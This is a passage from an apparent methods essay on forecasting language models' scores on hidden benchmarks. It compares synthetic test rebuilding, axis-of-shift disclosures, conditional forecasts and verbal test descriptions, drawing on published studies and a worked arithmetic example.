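The least certain assumption is that a forecaster can write tests similar enough to the hidden one. Researchers have tested something close to this by rebuilding existing benchmarks and running the same models on the original and the copy. They usually want to compare models, so many report whether the copy ranks them in the same order, but a forecaster needs to know one model's score. If every model scores 20 points lower on the copy, the ranking is the same but the forecast is 20 points too low.

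Correlation between scores has the same weakness. Pearson correlation, the usual measure, equals 1 whenever the two sets of scores fall on a rising straight line, so the copy that is 20 points too hard would still have a correlation of 1. *EvalBuilder* (2026), a study of benchmarks built by language models, compares the score values as well as the rankings, and checks whether the agreement extends to held-out models.

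*YourBench* (2025) introduced a tool for turning documents into tests, and used it to rebuild seven subjects from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, from a few Wikipedia pages per subject. Several language models wrote the questions, and automatic checks removed duplicates and answers that the source didn't support. Each subject took less than five minutes and cost under $2. Ranking the models by their average score across subjects gave exactly the same order on the rebuilt test as on MMLU, but the correlation between original and rebuilt scores across individual pairs of model and subject was only 0.38.

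The figures below show the gaps in percentage points. They are averages over six of the eight models, calculated from the study's results for each subject. The last column averages the size of each model's gap, ignoring its direction.

| Subject | Original score | Rebuilt score | Average gap per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| International law | 76.2% | 73.5% | 3.1 points |
| Nutrition | 70.8% | 74.8% | 4.3 points |
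| Astronomy | 69.6% | 64.1% | 6.8 points |
| Virology | 49.8% | 55.9% | 7.4 points |
| Anatomy | 60.6% | 70.7% | 10.0 points |
| World religions | 78.1% | 51.3% | 26.8 points |
| Social science | 80.7% | 46.5% | 34.1 points |

A simulator who reported these rebuilt scores as forecasts would have a mean absolute error of about 13 points. The gaps between forecast and actual scores in international law and nutrition are small enough to be mostly sampling error, but the forecasts for world religions and social science would be useless. *YourBench* describes its questions as consistently harder than the originals, but for these six models they were easier on average in three of the seven subjects.

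The perfect ranking also deserves some caution. Several averages in the study's table do not match the subject scores they summarise, and the printed averages put two of the models in opposite orders on the copy and the original. Averages recalculated from the subject scores rank all six models identically on both, but two pairs of neighbouring models are less than half a point apart on the copy, so some luck was involved.

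Faulty questions may explain part of the fall in social science. All but the weakest model scored between 46% and 52% on the copy, although their original scores ranged from 80% to 92%. Scores would likely bunch like this if many questions had wrong or ambiguous answers. Annotators who checked questions the tool had written from other documents judged about 85% of them valid.

Majurski and Matuszek (2025) report closer agreement in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*. They used twelve question-answering datasets in which people had written questions about given passages. A language model read each passage, listed its topics and wrote a question on each one. They then compared models' accuracy on the new and original questions. For multiple-choice questions from a mixture of five generating models, the rank correlation was 0.91 and the correlation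 between accuracies was 0.74. With a correlation of 0.74, a linear fit on the new accuracies explains about 55% of the variation in the original ones (0.74² ≈ 0.55), so an estimate for any one model could still be quite wrong.

Their simulator worked from the passages that the original questions were about, which is more than most disclosures would provide. A language model had also rewritten the human questions so that they made sense without the passage, which may have made the two sets more alike. In another test, the researchers used less closely matched material. They rebuilt six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, using open textbooks that did not always cover the same topics. The rank correlation was 0.83 and the accuracy correlation was 0.78, which is strong for a forecaster who knows little more than the subject.

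The results depended heavily on which model wrote the copies. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy on Llama 4 Maverick's copies had a correlation of 0.82 with accuracy on the originals, compared with only 0.28 for GPT-4.1-mini's copies. GPT-4.1-mini wrote long questions with so much detail that nearly every model scored close to 100%. The ranking of models held up better, with a correlation of 0.75. A capable model can therefore write a poor copy, and a forecaster who sees every model succeed on it might take the result as good news about the target.

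Cost is unlikely to stop a forecaster from generating a copy of the test set. An average run with the most expensive generating model in the study cost about $16, including the evaluation. Checking the results takes more work, since the researchers found faults in 9 of the 120 textbook questions they reviewed by hand. That 7.5% error rate limits how closely an unchecked copy can match a test whose answers are all correct.

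### Difficulty is hard to describe

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that tests are not easy to rebuild, even from very detailed instructions. The researchers rebuilt parts of two reading tests, CondaQA, which covers reasoning about negation, and DROP, which covers reasoning about quantities. They had the guidelines given to the original human writers and used passages from the original datasets. If a written disclosure could completely determine a test's content, this one should have come close.

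GPT-4-Turbo did badly when the team gave it prompts based on the human instructions, so they wrote new prompts over several rounds. For each passage, they generated eight questions and kept the first that passed a series of checks. In the final samples, one team member judged 73% of the CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions valid. Sixteen researchers compared human and generated items, and often judged that the generated ones followed the guidelines better. For the accuracy comparison, the team used only valid generated items for which at least two of three human annotators agreed on the answer.

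The generated tests were still easier. These scores are for the basic questions. CondaQA is scored by accuracy, and DROP by how much the words in the answer overlap with those in the correct one.

| Model | CondaQA, original | CondaQA, rebuilt | DROP, original | DROP, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
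| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

On CondaQA the ranking changes substantially, with GPT-4o moving from last place to first. On DROP the five models keep the same order, but every score rises by 17 to 24 points, so even perfect agreement in ranking would not have prevented a large forecasting error.

The DROP gap may overstate the problem. Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the original scores in their sample look low. On the larger set of original questions, o3-mini scored 84.3 and Llama 3.3 scored 70.9, which would leave gaps of only 7 and 4 points. The study also used only two datasets and one generating model, from April 2024. Newer models may write harder questions if asked to. However, the researchers suspect that their quality checks made the questions easier, and they could not get valid questions without those checks.

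They attribute this to human writers interpreting guidelines in their own ways and adding touches that nobody asked for, which makes some items less tidy and harder. A description of the test leaves these habits out because the people who wrote it may not have noticed them. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) offers similar evidence from exam questions. Its researchers had models from Google and OpenAI write multiple-choice questions, then compared them with questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. Two judge models both rated the generated questions equivalent to the originals in clarity and accuracy, but not in overall difficulty.

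Machine-written text can also change results even when the task looks the same. *SHELF* (2026), which presents a machine-written benchmark for library cataloguing and related tasks, cites evidence that neural search systems rank machine-written passages well above equivalent human ones. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found a substantial gap between how well models grade real students' mathematical reasoning and how well they grade synthetic solutions.

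The gap is smaller in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), which tested models as graders on human and synthetic sets of competition proofs. Results on the two sets had a correlation of 0.89. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the correct grades, the models scored 0.07 lower on the human set. A simulator could subtract 0.07 from the synthetic-set score and do well for most of the models. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Thinking did markedly worse on the synthetic set, so the correction would make a forecast for that model worse.

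### How much a description of behaviour leaves open

Descriptions leave even more open when a test measures behaviour instead of correct answers. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an Anthropic tool that turns a written description of a behaviour, with or without example conversations, into a test for it. One model works out what to measure, invents scenarios, and plays the user and any software tools while the target model responds. A judge model then scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and the result is usually the share of conversations that score 7 or more. The researchers used the tool to build tests of four behaviours, which took only a few days to design and generate, and ran them on 16 models.

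A description of a behaviour is often enough for a tool to detect it. Gupta and colleagues gave models instructions that produced ten odd habits, and their tool distinguished the altered models from the ordinary ones in nine cases without seeing any examples. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model already showed the habit about as often. Estimating how often a behaviour would occur on someone else's test is much harder, and the researchers warn that their scenarios are unlikely to match the distribution in existing benchmarks.

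The researchers used their tool to repeat a published Anthropic test of how far four Claude models favoured themselves when judging options, one of which was supposedly their own. Given four examples in the style of the original test, the tool ranked the models in the same order. The scores could not be compared, because the original measured a percentage change and the repeat measured the share of conversations that showed the bias. Adding one example to the description raised the measured rate, and further examples made little difference. Without examples, the model writing the scenarios chose a different format, which the researchers considered equally valid. A forecaster working from the description alone could therefore have written a reasonable test and got a much lower rate.

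Different models also produce different tests from the same description. The researchers asked for 100 political questions based on one definition of political bias. When GPT-5 wrote them, or when the writing model could search the web, most were neutral. Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than the other models did. Another trial tested for a habit of growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The researchers kept the scenarios fixed and changed the model that played the user. With GPT-5 as the user, the altered and ordinary models differed by about 1 point on the ten-point scale, compared with about 6 when other models played the user.

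These results show that w in the derivation is large. Someone who knew the target model perfectly would still not know whether the hidden questions were neutral or slanted, or how hard the simulated user would push. An organiser can estimate w before running a prediction evaluation by asking several people or models to write tests from the same disclosure, then comparing the target's scores on them. *BenchBench* (2026) collects roughly this kind of data. It extracts a "domain card" from an existing benchmark, listing the benchmark's subtopics, typical terms, and constraints on language and format. Several models then write tests from the card, and the released results show how each answering model did on each writer's test.

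### Correcting a biased copy

The derivation assumed that the simulator's tests, though uncertain, were no easier or harder on average than the ones the organiser might have written. Gill and colleagues' results show that this can fail. If the copies score b points higher or lower on average than real tests that fit the same disclosure, then

simulator's expected squared error = σ²(1 + 1/k) + b²

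Writing more tests reduces the 1/k term but does not change b. In the arithmetic example, four tests give a typical error of 4.8 points when b is zero. If the simulator's word problems are 6 points too easy, the typical error rises to 7.7 points, and even unlimited tests would only reduce it to 7.4.

An expert avoids this bias only by judging more accurately how hard the hidden items are. Knowing how the model handles difficult questions does not help an expert who expects easy ones. The initial evaluations may give the expert and the simulator the same clue about difficulty, since the expert can study how the organiser writes questions and the simulator can imitate those questions.

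The simulator can also measure b by rebuilding one of the initial evaluations, comparing the copy's score with the known score, and applying the same correction to the copy of the hidden test. Gill and colleagues' figures suggest that this is risky when the two tests differ a lot. On average, models scored 7 points higher on their copy of CondaQA than on the original, and 21 points higher on their copy of DROP, so a correction learned on the first would leave an error of 14 points on the second (setting aside the different scoring rules). In the *YourBench* results, the corrections for virology and world religions have opposite signs. A correction should transfer better when the same people wrote both tests and changed only one property, such as the number of steps in a problem, but neither study examined that case.

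Someone with the original items can check a copy much more thoroughly. For *Benchmark Inflation* (2024), researchers rebuilt part of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, to find out whether its public availability had inflated models' scores. They accepted the copy only after four statistical tests had failed to show that the two sets came from different distributions. A forecaster can't run such tests because the original items are hidden, but the organiser can run them afterwards to find out how close the forecaster's copy was.

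Other models' scores on the hidden test would give the simulator another way to correct a copy. On DROP, all five models scored higher on the copy than on the original, by similar amounts. If a forecaster knew four models' original scores and subtracted the average difference from the fifth model's score on the copy, the forecast would miss by 2 to 5 points, instead of 17 to 24 without the correction. Publishing a leaderboard for the hidden test that omits only the target model therefore makes simulation considerably more accurate.

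## Disclosing only what changes between the known and the hidden tests

An organiser who worries that forecasters will rebuild the hidden test can disclose only how it differs from the known one, for example that "the hidden problems are longer". This gives forecasters little to copy if they try to simulate the test. Whether an expert can forecast well from it depends on what the organiser says about the difference.

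### Property, direction, distance and other changes

In an axis-only disclosure, organisers name the property that changes, such as the number of steps in a problem. They may also give the direction of the change (more steps or fewer) and the distance from the known tests, in steps, years or some other unit. They may state whether anything else changes, but can easily forget to.

In the arithmetic example, accuracy falls by 3 points with each added step, down to 90% at four steps. Extending this trend as a straight line gives, for problems with x steps,

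accuracy = 102 − 3x

| What the organiser says | What the forecaster can predict | Forecast from the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| The number of steps changes | A curve of accuracy against steps | 102 − 3x |
| The hidden problems have more than four steps | The sign of the change | Below 90% |
| Both hidden tests have more than four steps, and test A has more than test B | An ordering of the tests | A scores below B |
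| The hidden problems have five steps | A single number | 87% |
| The hidden problems have twelve steps | A single number | 66% |

The forecast for twelve steps is much less reliable than the one for five, because it extends a trend observed over two steps by another eight. Real declines can be far steeper. On *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of school mathematics problems in Bangla, every model scored above 70% on problems with one or two steps and below 50% on problems with four or more.

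Correct signs and orderings are weak evidence that a forecaster understands the model. A random ordering of four tests has only a 1 in 24 chance of being right, but a forecaster who has never seen the model can find the right order by assuming that longer problems are harder. An organiser learns more from an ordering that common sense would get wrong.

None of the disclosures in the table mentions irrelevant numbers, so even a forecaster told the true lengths would predict 82.5%, when the actual result is 64%. A forecaster told only "more steps" who guessed twelve would predict 66% and miss by 2 points, because overestimating the length happens to make up for not knowing about the irrelevant numbers.

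A hidden second change is especially troublesome when its effect depends on the first. In *BanglaMATH*, two models lost about 20% of their accuracy when each problem included two irrelevant numbers. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) reports that irrelevant information does more damage in problems that need more steps. A forecaster who had measured the damage on problems with few steps would therefore underestimate it on problems with many.

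An organiser can isolate some properties by editing existing items. *BanglaMATH* adds four versions of each original problem, with one to four irrelevant numbers. The number of steps is harder to isolate, since an eight-step problem also has more text and more quantities to track. The organiser can list what stays fixed, such as the topics, the range of numbers, the prompt and the scoring rule, instead of promising that nothing else changes.

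### Conditional forecasts

A forecaster who doesn't know the distance between the known and hidden tests can submit a rule instead of a number, such as "if the problems have x steps, the score will be y". The organiser then puts the true x into the rule and grades the result. This lets the organiser keep the distance secret without penalising anyone for guessing it wrongly. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates a similar way of describing performance, with six systems whose success varies with two conditions, "windingness" and "fogginess".

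Conditional forecasts also make it possible to spot lucky guesses. The forecaster who guessed twelve steps missed by only 2 points, but that forecaster's rule, 102 − 3x, gives 82.5% at the true lengths, which misses by 18.5 points. The organiser has to choose the hidden lengths before seeing the rules, since a later choice could favour one forecaster.

If the hidden test mixes several lengths, the organiser should apply the rule to each length and average the results. Applying the rule once, to the average length, gives the same answer if the rule is a straight line but not if it is a curve. Suppose a forecaster predicts 88%, 84%, 72% and 48% for five to eight steps. The average of these predictions is 73%, but the curve gives about 78% at the average length of 6.5 steps.

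A rule can also cover conditions that the organiser hasn't mentioned. In the running example, if s is the share of problems with an irrelevant number, which spoils about 45% of otherwise correct answers, the expert's rule is

accuracy = (102 − 3x)(1 − 0.45s)

With the true lengths and s = 0.5, this gives 64%. The expert needs no details of the hidden test but has to think of irrelevant numbers. Nobody can write a rule that covers every possible condition, so conditional forecasts make up for an undisclosed distance much better than for an undisclosed property. An organiser who doesn't want to reveal which properties change could name five, change only two of them, and ask for a rule that covers all five.

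Forecasters who can run the model can still simulate the hidden test. If only length changes, they could write 100 problems at each length from five to twelve, run the model on all 800 and submit the resulting curve. The work grows quickly as more properties change, since three properties with five levels each make 125 combinations, or 12,500 problems at 100 each. Forecasters could test fewer combinations and assume that the effects multiply, as they do in the expert's rule, but that assumption is a claim about how the model generalises.

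### Forecasting along an axis of time

Time has an obvious direction and unit, which makes it a good test of axis-only disclosure. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained separate models of 411 million parameters, each on a single year of web text from one of three collections that together span 2013 to 2025. They then measured each model's loss, its error in predicting the next token, on text from the other years. Some years are harder to predict than others, so they compared each result with that of a model trained on the test year itself:

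excess loss = (loss on year t after training on year s) − (loss on year t after training on year t)

Excess loss rose smoothly as the gap between the training and test years grew. It rose faster when models were trained on older text and tested on newer text than in the reverse case. To predict the loss, a forecaster therefore needs to know both the size and direction of the gap.

Benchmark scores were less consistent. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on questions from different years. Both did worse on newer items in SCIDOCA, which asks which paper a passage cites, and better on newer items in StreamingQA, which asks about the news. So forecasters who are told that the hidden items are newer still can't tell whether scores will rise or fall, unless they have earlier results from the same task.

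Forecasts based on such results can be quite accurate. The researchers ran 13 open models, six of them also in a reasoning mode, on 12 datasets with dated items, and compared several ways of predicting the next period's score. They also used published results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. The figures below are mean absolute errors in percentage points.

| Forecasting method | 12 datasets, next year | 12 datasets, next month | LiveCodeBench, next month |
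|---|---|---|---|
| Average all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Extend a straight line through past scores | 2.8 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Repeat the latest score | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Use Chronos-2, a general forecasting model | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

These methods use no information about the hidden items except their date. Repeating the latest score predicted the next year's score better than the straight line did, so organisers should try both as baselines. The errors were small partly because most scores changed little from one period to the next. On LiveCodeBench, even the best methods missed by 8.5 points.

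Older results were less useful. In an analysis that combined related LiveCodeBench models, the average error was 8.2 points when predicting a month's score from the previous month's, and 18.7 points when predicting it from the score a year earlier.

Much of this forecasting skill was not specific to any one model. Thomas and colleagues split each error on the 12 datasets into a part common to all the models and a remainder specific to one. At the monthly scale, repeating the latest score cut the total error by 19.8% compared with averaging all past scores, but cut the model-specific error by only 3.3%. The latest score mostly reflected how hard recent items were for every model. An organiser who wants to measure understanding of one model should therefore also compare the forecast with the average change across other models.

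A newer date can also mean that many other properties of the text have changed. The mix of topics in all three text collections changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl, the web archive they were drawn from, expanded its coverage. The number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. A forecaster told only that the text was a year newer would not have known to expect these changes.

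### Shifts without a common scale

Many shifts can't be placed on a scale, and a forecaster may then learn little about one shift from a result on another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, using eight datasets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some of the datasets contain ordinary material, such as science exam questions, and others were built to catch models that rely on shortcuts.

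The team gave models a little extra training on one dataset, either SNLI or MNLI, and tested them on the other seven. A model that does well on the dataset it was trained on usually does better on the others too, so the method removes this effect.

1. Save copies of the model throughout the extra training, and test each copy on all eight datasets.
2. For each unfamiliar dataset, fit a curve that predicts its score from the score on the familiar one.
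3. Calculate how far each copy's score lies above or below the curve.
4. Correlate these differences between each pair of unfamiliar datasets.

The table gives the correlations between SciTail (the science exam questions) and RTE (a general test of inference). Copies that did unexpectedly well on one dataset tended to do unexpectedly well on the other if the correlation is positive, and unexpectedly badly if it is negative.

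| Model | Extra training on MNLI | Extra training on SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.74 | −0.07 |
| OPT 13B | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| OPT 30B | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| OLMo2 7B | −0.93 | 0.53 |
| OLMo2 13B | −0.74 | 0.59 |
| OLMo2 32B | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| SmolLM 3B | 0.58 | 0.75 |

Most of the correlations are positive, but OLMo2 7B's goes from strongly negative to positive when only the training dataset changes. Boglioni and colleagues first reported the lack of a general pattern in December 2025, for OPT and OLMo2, and later added SmolLM. They describe SmolLM's results as more stable than OPT 2.7B's. All 21 of its correlations are positive after training on MNLI, but nine are negative after training on SNLI.

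Telling forecasters only that the hidden test is "an inference test from another source" is nearly useless, because the description fits both MNLI and PAWS. After training on SNLI, OPT 30B scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing would score 50%. PAWS is one of the datasets built to catch models that rely on shortcuts, and a forecaster could not have predicted the low score on it from the MNLI result.

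Unfamiliar scores may still be predictable despite these results. The correlations describe what remains after the researchers account for the familiar score, and their fitted curves missed the unfamiliar scores by only 1.4 points on average. But fitting the curves required scores from the unfamiliar datasets, which forecasters don't have. The study also covers only one task, and its largest models have about 30 billion parameters.

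The contrast with Thomas and colleagues' results comes largely from what the forecaster already knows. Their methods used earlier points on the same axis for the same task. Boglioni and colleagues' datasets differ from the training data in several unrelated ways, so the scores on them are not points along a single axis.

### A law with one changed quantity

When researchers can vary a single quantity and hold the rest fixed, forecasters can make precise predictions even if they are told little. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, withheld part of the training signal for particular skills. A forecaster therefore has to predict how a differently trained model will do on the same test.

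One of the skills was responding to check in chess. The models still saw every move, but the researchers trained them to predict the reply to check in only a fraction f of cases. They compared models that were equally good at predicting everything else. The score q is the probability that a model gives to legal escapes from check, as a share of its total for legal moves and moves that leave the king in danger. The law concerns the log odds of this score, ln(q/(1 − q)):

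change in log odds = κ ln[(f + τ)/(1 + τ)]

Here τ measures how much the rest of the training teaches the skill, relative to the skill's own examples, and κ allows for differences between test positions. Marosi and Antal fitted both on some models and used them to predict the results of others. The held-out models had smaller values of f, different sizes or a different training schedule, and the largest had 3 billion parameters. The median errors were 0.026 to 0.040 in log odds, which is at most about 1 percentage point. Each prediction started from the known results of a model trained on all the examples.

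To use f, a forecaster also needs a theory of how it affects the score. With 10% of the examples, the log odds fell by an average of 1.07 in the models with 9.7 million parameters. A forecaster who assumed that the odds fall in proportion to the number of examples would have predicted a fall of 2.30. For a model that would score 90% with all the examples, that assumption gives a forecast of 47%, while the measured fall gives about 76%. The assumption ignores τ. A version of the law that estimates τ from a model with none of the examples predicted a fall of 1.03.

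Two forecasters could therefore both be told "we kept 10% of the examples" and differ by almost 30 points because only one understands how the model learns. The disclosure leaves them almost nothing to guess about the test, so the difference in their errors is good evidence of a difference in understanding.

The version with no fitted parameters did much worse on some other skills, missing by 0.26 to 0.80 in log odds on five skills from Othello, molecular notation and web text, and by 1.7 on a bracket-matching skill. An error of 1.7 is about 35 percentage points when the true score is 50%. Fitting the parameters to each skill cut the errors to between 0.10 and 0.42. So even with the right kind of law, a forecaster needs some results for the skill in question.

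### When the axis is enough

Telling forecasters only which axis changes is enough when they already have results at several points along it, the hidden test lies close to those points, and the organiser can truthfully say what stays fixed. The chess experiment comes closest to meeting these conditions. In the arithmetic example, if nothing else changes, the known results support a forecast for five-step problems much better than one for twelve-step problems.

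If the hidden test introduces a property that was absent from every known test, forecasters have no trend to extend. Irrelevant numbers are such a property. The organiser can add an initial evaluation that contains some, or describe the hidden test more fully.

Artificial tests satisfy these conditions more easily than realistic ones. Chan notes that simple environments may give clearer insight into generalisation, but the insight may not apply to real use. An organiser who chooses a clean axis to make forecasts interpretable may measure how well forecasters understand a shift that matters little in practice.

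### "Harder" and "more realistic"

Telling forecasters that "the hidden problems are harder" is ambiguous about which property changes, because the problems could be harder for the model or for people. The first meaning reveals that the model's performance drops, while under the second the model may not do any worse. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) describes a hypothetical chess computer that can beat a world champion but lose to an amateur. A forecaster who relied on its opponents' strength would predict its results badly.

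The organiser can fix this by saying how they measured difficulty. They might use the number of steps, the share of students who solved each problem, or the average score of several other models. Other models' scores are probably the best guide to the target model's score, but they also leave forecasters much less to work out themselves.

"More realistic" is even vaguer, because it can cover several of the changes Chan suggests at once, such as new tools and more varied inputs. Web search could raise the score while messy inputs lower it, so the forecaster can't even predict whether the score will rise or fall. For the arithmetic test, "more realistic" might mean irrelevant numbers, spelling mistakes, awkward decimals or access to a calculator.

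An organiser who builds the test can introduce these changes one at a time and ask for a forecast at each stage. In the arithmetic example, the forecaster would first predict accuracy on longer problems, and then on longer problems with irrelevant numbers. If only the second forecast is wrong, the forecaster probably misjudged the effect of the irrelevant numbers, or how they interact with length. This approach doesn't work if the hidden items come from real users' requests, where many properties change together and the organiser may not know all of them. Forecasters then need a description of the items or a sample of them.

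## Describing the test in words

A verbal description covers what the hidden items contain, in what proportions, and how the organiser will run and score the test, but it includes no actual items. Unlike a disclosure that only names the axis of shift, it can describe several changes at once and give the frequency of each.

### What a description can state

The table gives a precise description of the arithmetic test, part by part. A subgroup is a set of items that share a property, such as all the six-step problems.

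| Part | Statement for the arithmetic test | What a forecaster might wrongly assume without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Solve arithmetic word problems in English. | The test includes algebra or geometry. |
| Source of items | The organiser wrote them this year, in the style of the initial evaluations. | They come from a textbook that the model saw in training. |
| Format | The answer is a whole number, with no options to choose from. | The model can score 25% by guessing among four options. |
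| Difficulty cues | Some problems mention one true but useless number, such as a date or an age. | Every number matters. |
| Subgroup shares | A quarter of the problems need five steps, a quarter six, a quarter seven and a quarter eight. Half the problems of each length contain a useless number. | Most problems are short, or few contain a useless number. |
| Prompting | The model sees one problem at a time, with no worked examples, and may write out its working. | The model has to answer immediately. |
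| Scoring rule | A program checks whether the last number in the reply is the correct answer. | A person reads the reply and gives partial credit. |

The scoring rule can change a model's score a good deal. Under this rule, the reply "18 dollars, for 6 bags" is marked wrong, because the last number is 6. A model that solves 70% of the problems but ends one correct reply in ten this way scores 63%. When the model works as an agent that acts through software tools, the description should also cover those tools. *Agent psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and Fried, 2026) estimates how much the software around a model contributes to its success on coding tasks, separately from the model itself. The results suggest that the environment and the grading substantially affect measured performance.

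The description of where the items come from should include their date. A model's score on a benchmark can depend on the year the questions come from, as Thomas and colleagues found with GPT-5.6.

### A vague and a precise description

If an organiser writes only "The hidden test contains longer word problems, some with distracting information," even an expert can't forecast the score precisely. Under the expert's earlier rule, accuracy is (102 − 3x)(1 − 0.45s) for x steps and a share s of problems with an irrelevant number. If "longer" could mean anything from five to twelve steps, and "some" anything from 10% to 90%, the score could be anywhere from 39% to 83%. The expert can safely forecast little more than that the model will score below the 90% it gets on four-step problems.

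The precise description supports a forecast of a single number, which depends on what the forecaster believes about the model.

| What the forecaster takes into account | Calculation | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step lengths only | (87 + 84 + 81 + 78) / 4 | 82.5% | 18.5 points |
| Step lengths, and a belief that an irrelevant number costs 30 points | 82.5 − 0.5 × 30 | 67.5% | 3.5 points |
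| Step lengths, and the true cost of 37 points | 82.5 − 0.5 × 37 | 64% | 0 |

The description gives the lengths and the share of one half, but the forecaster has to estimate the 30 points. Two people with the same description can therefore differ by 15 points because one thinks the model will ignore irrelevant numbers and the other doesn't. The organiser wants to measure this kind of disagreement about the model.

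Stating the subgroups also lets the organiser ask for a forecast for each one. The forecaster who expects a 30-point loss predicts 82.5% on the ordinary problems and 52.5% on those with an irrelevant number. The model scores 82.5% and 45.5%, so the forecaster judged the effect of length correctly but underestimated the effect of irrelevant numbers by 7 points.

### Forecasting published scores from descriptions

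The largest study of forecasting scores from written descriptions alone is *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, by Jungsoo Park and colleagues. Their dataset, EvalCast (called PRECOG in an earlier version of the paper), has 2,290 records from 1,519 papers. Each record pairs a description of a test with the score that GPT-4 or GPT-4o got on it. Because the two models are similar, most of the variation in scores came from the tests.

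1. They took one score from a results table in a published paper and converted it to a scale from 0 to 100.
2. If another paper had introduced the dataset, they found that one too.
3. GPT-5-mini read both papers and described the task, the data collection, the metric, the signs of difficulty, the subset of items, the prompting and any other settings.
4. The description left out the dataset's name, all results and all summary statistics.
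5. If the papers did not support the record, the researchers discarded it.

In a sample of 60 descriptions, human checkers found one that failed to hide the dataset's identity and none that gave away the score. The descriptions did less well on preserving detail, averaging 3.94 out of 5. However, GPT-5-mini was given the score while writing them, to help it find the right experiment. A poor score may lead it to emphasise what makes the test hard, and a check for stated scores would not catch that.

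The forecaster then read the description and predicted the score, without seeing any items. The table gives mean absolute errors in points.

| Forecaster | 2023–2024 records | 2025 records |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all the scores being predicted | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Scores of the most similar descriptions | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.8 |

On the 2025 records, GPT-5's error was about 36% smaller than the baseline's. The baseline predicts the same score for every test, but the records mix accuracy with measures such as word overlap, on which even good answers can score low. Some of GPT-5's lead may therefore come just from predicting scores that are typical of each measure.

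An error of 14.8 points is also large for most purposes. On the arithmetic test, it is the difference between 64% and 79%.

Park and colleagues also asked seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning to forecast 20 accuracy scores each (140 in total). The students had the same descriptions as GPT-5, could not search for anything, and were supposed to spend two or three minutes on each forecast. Their mean absolute error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for using the average score as every forecast. GPT-5 did better than the students on the same items. The sample is small and three minutes is very little time to think about an unfamiliar experiment, so this result doesn't establish that experts forecast badly from descriptions.

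GPT-5 rated its confidence in each forecast with one of ten phrases, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Its average error tended to fall as the researchers restricted the set to more confident forecasts. The error fell more steeply on the 2023–2024 records, perhaps because GPT-5's training data included similar examples. An organiser could collect the same confidence ratings from human forecasters, as long as they have to forecast every test, because those who can skip the difficult ones will look more accurate than they are.

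### Memory and the live test

GPT-5 might have memorised some of the published scores. But its error was almost the same on the 2025 records, which appeared after its training data ended, so memorisation of the exact results can't explain much of its performance. Older results on the same datasets could still have helped, since most of the 2025 records use datasets from earlier papers. However, the error on new datasets was only slightly higher, at 15.1 points compared with 14.7.

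As a stricter check, the researchers collected papers released between 5 and 23 September 2025 and ran the forecasts before search engines had indexed them. This produced 79 records from 52 papers. GPT-5 had a mean absolute error of 15.0 points, or 14.1 with web search, while always predicting the average score gave an error of 25.5. On the 23 records where GPT-5 with search was more than 50% confident, its error was 9.3. The researchers also had GPT-5 forecast their own paper's main result before it was searchable. It predicted an average error of 16.0 points, and the actual figure was 14.7.

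### What the forecaster gets from the words

The clearest example in the study involves word puzzles from an American radio show. Callers solve some live in a few seconds, and listeners have a week to work on the others. The descriptions of the two sets cover similar wordplay and include the same scoring rule, which counts a reply as correct if it contains the right answer. They differ mainly in their cues about difficulty. The live puzzles have an explicit pattern and need little reasoning, while the weekly ones often require several steps and a search through many possible answers. GPT-5 predicted that GPT-4o would solve 68% of the live puzzles and 14% of the weekly ones. GPT-4o actually solved 65% and 6%.

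Park and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, and its errors of 3 and 8 points are well below their average error. Still, it shows how much a forecast can depend on a few sentences about difficulty. Describing both sets only as "word puzzles from a radio show" would not have explained the gap of almost 60 points between them.

The researchers varied only the number of possible answers, from 2 to 20, in 50 descriptions of multiple-choice or classification tests to see how the forecasts respond to a single detail. Predicted scores tended to fall as the number rose in all 50 cases, by an average of 15.6 points. A fall is sensible, but nobody built the altered tests, so its predicted size could be wrong.

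They also sorted the 100 largest errors in predicting accuracy. In 34 of them, the forecast stayed too close to the score a model would get by guessing. In 32, it underestimated how mistakes build up over several steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will solve about 81% of four-step problems but only 66% of eight-step ones, so a forecaster who expects 95% accuracy on both will be far too optimistic. The description may have contributed to some of the errors, since in 35 of the 100 cases it was unclear what score guessing would get. An organiser can fix this by stating that score in the description.

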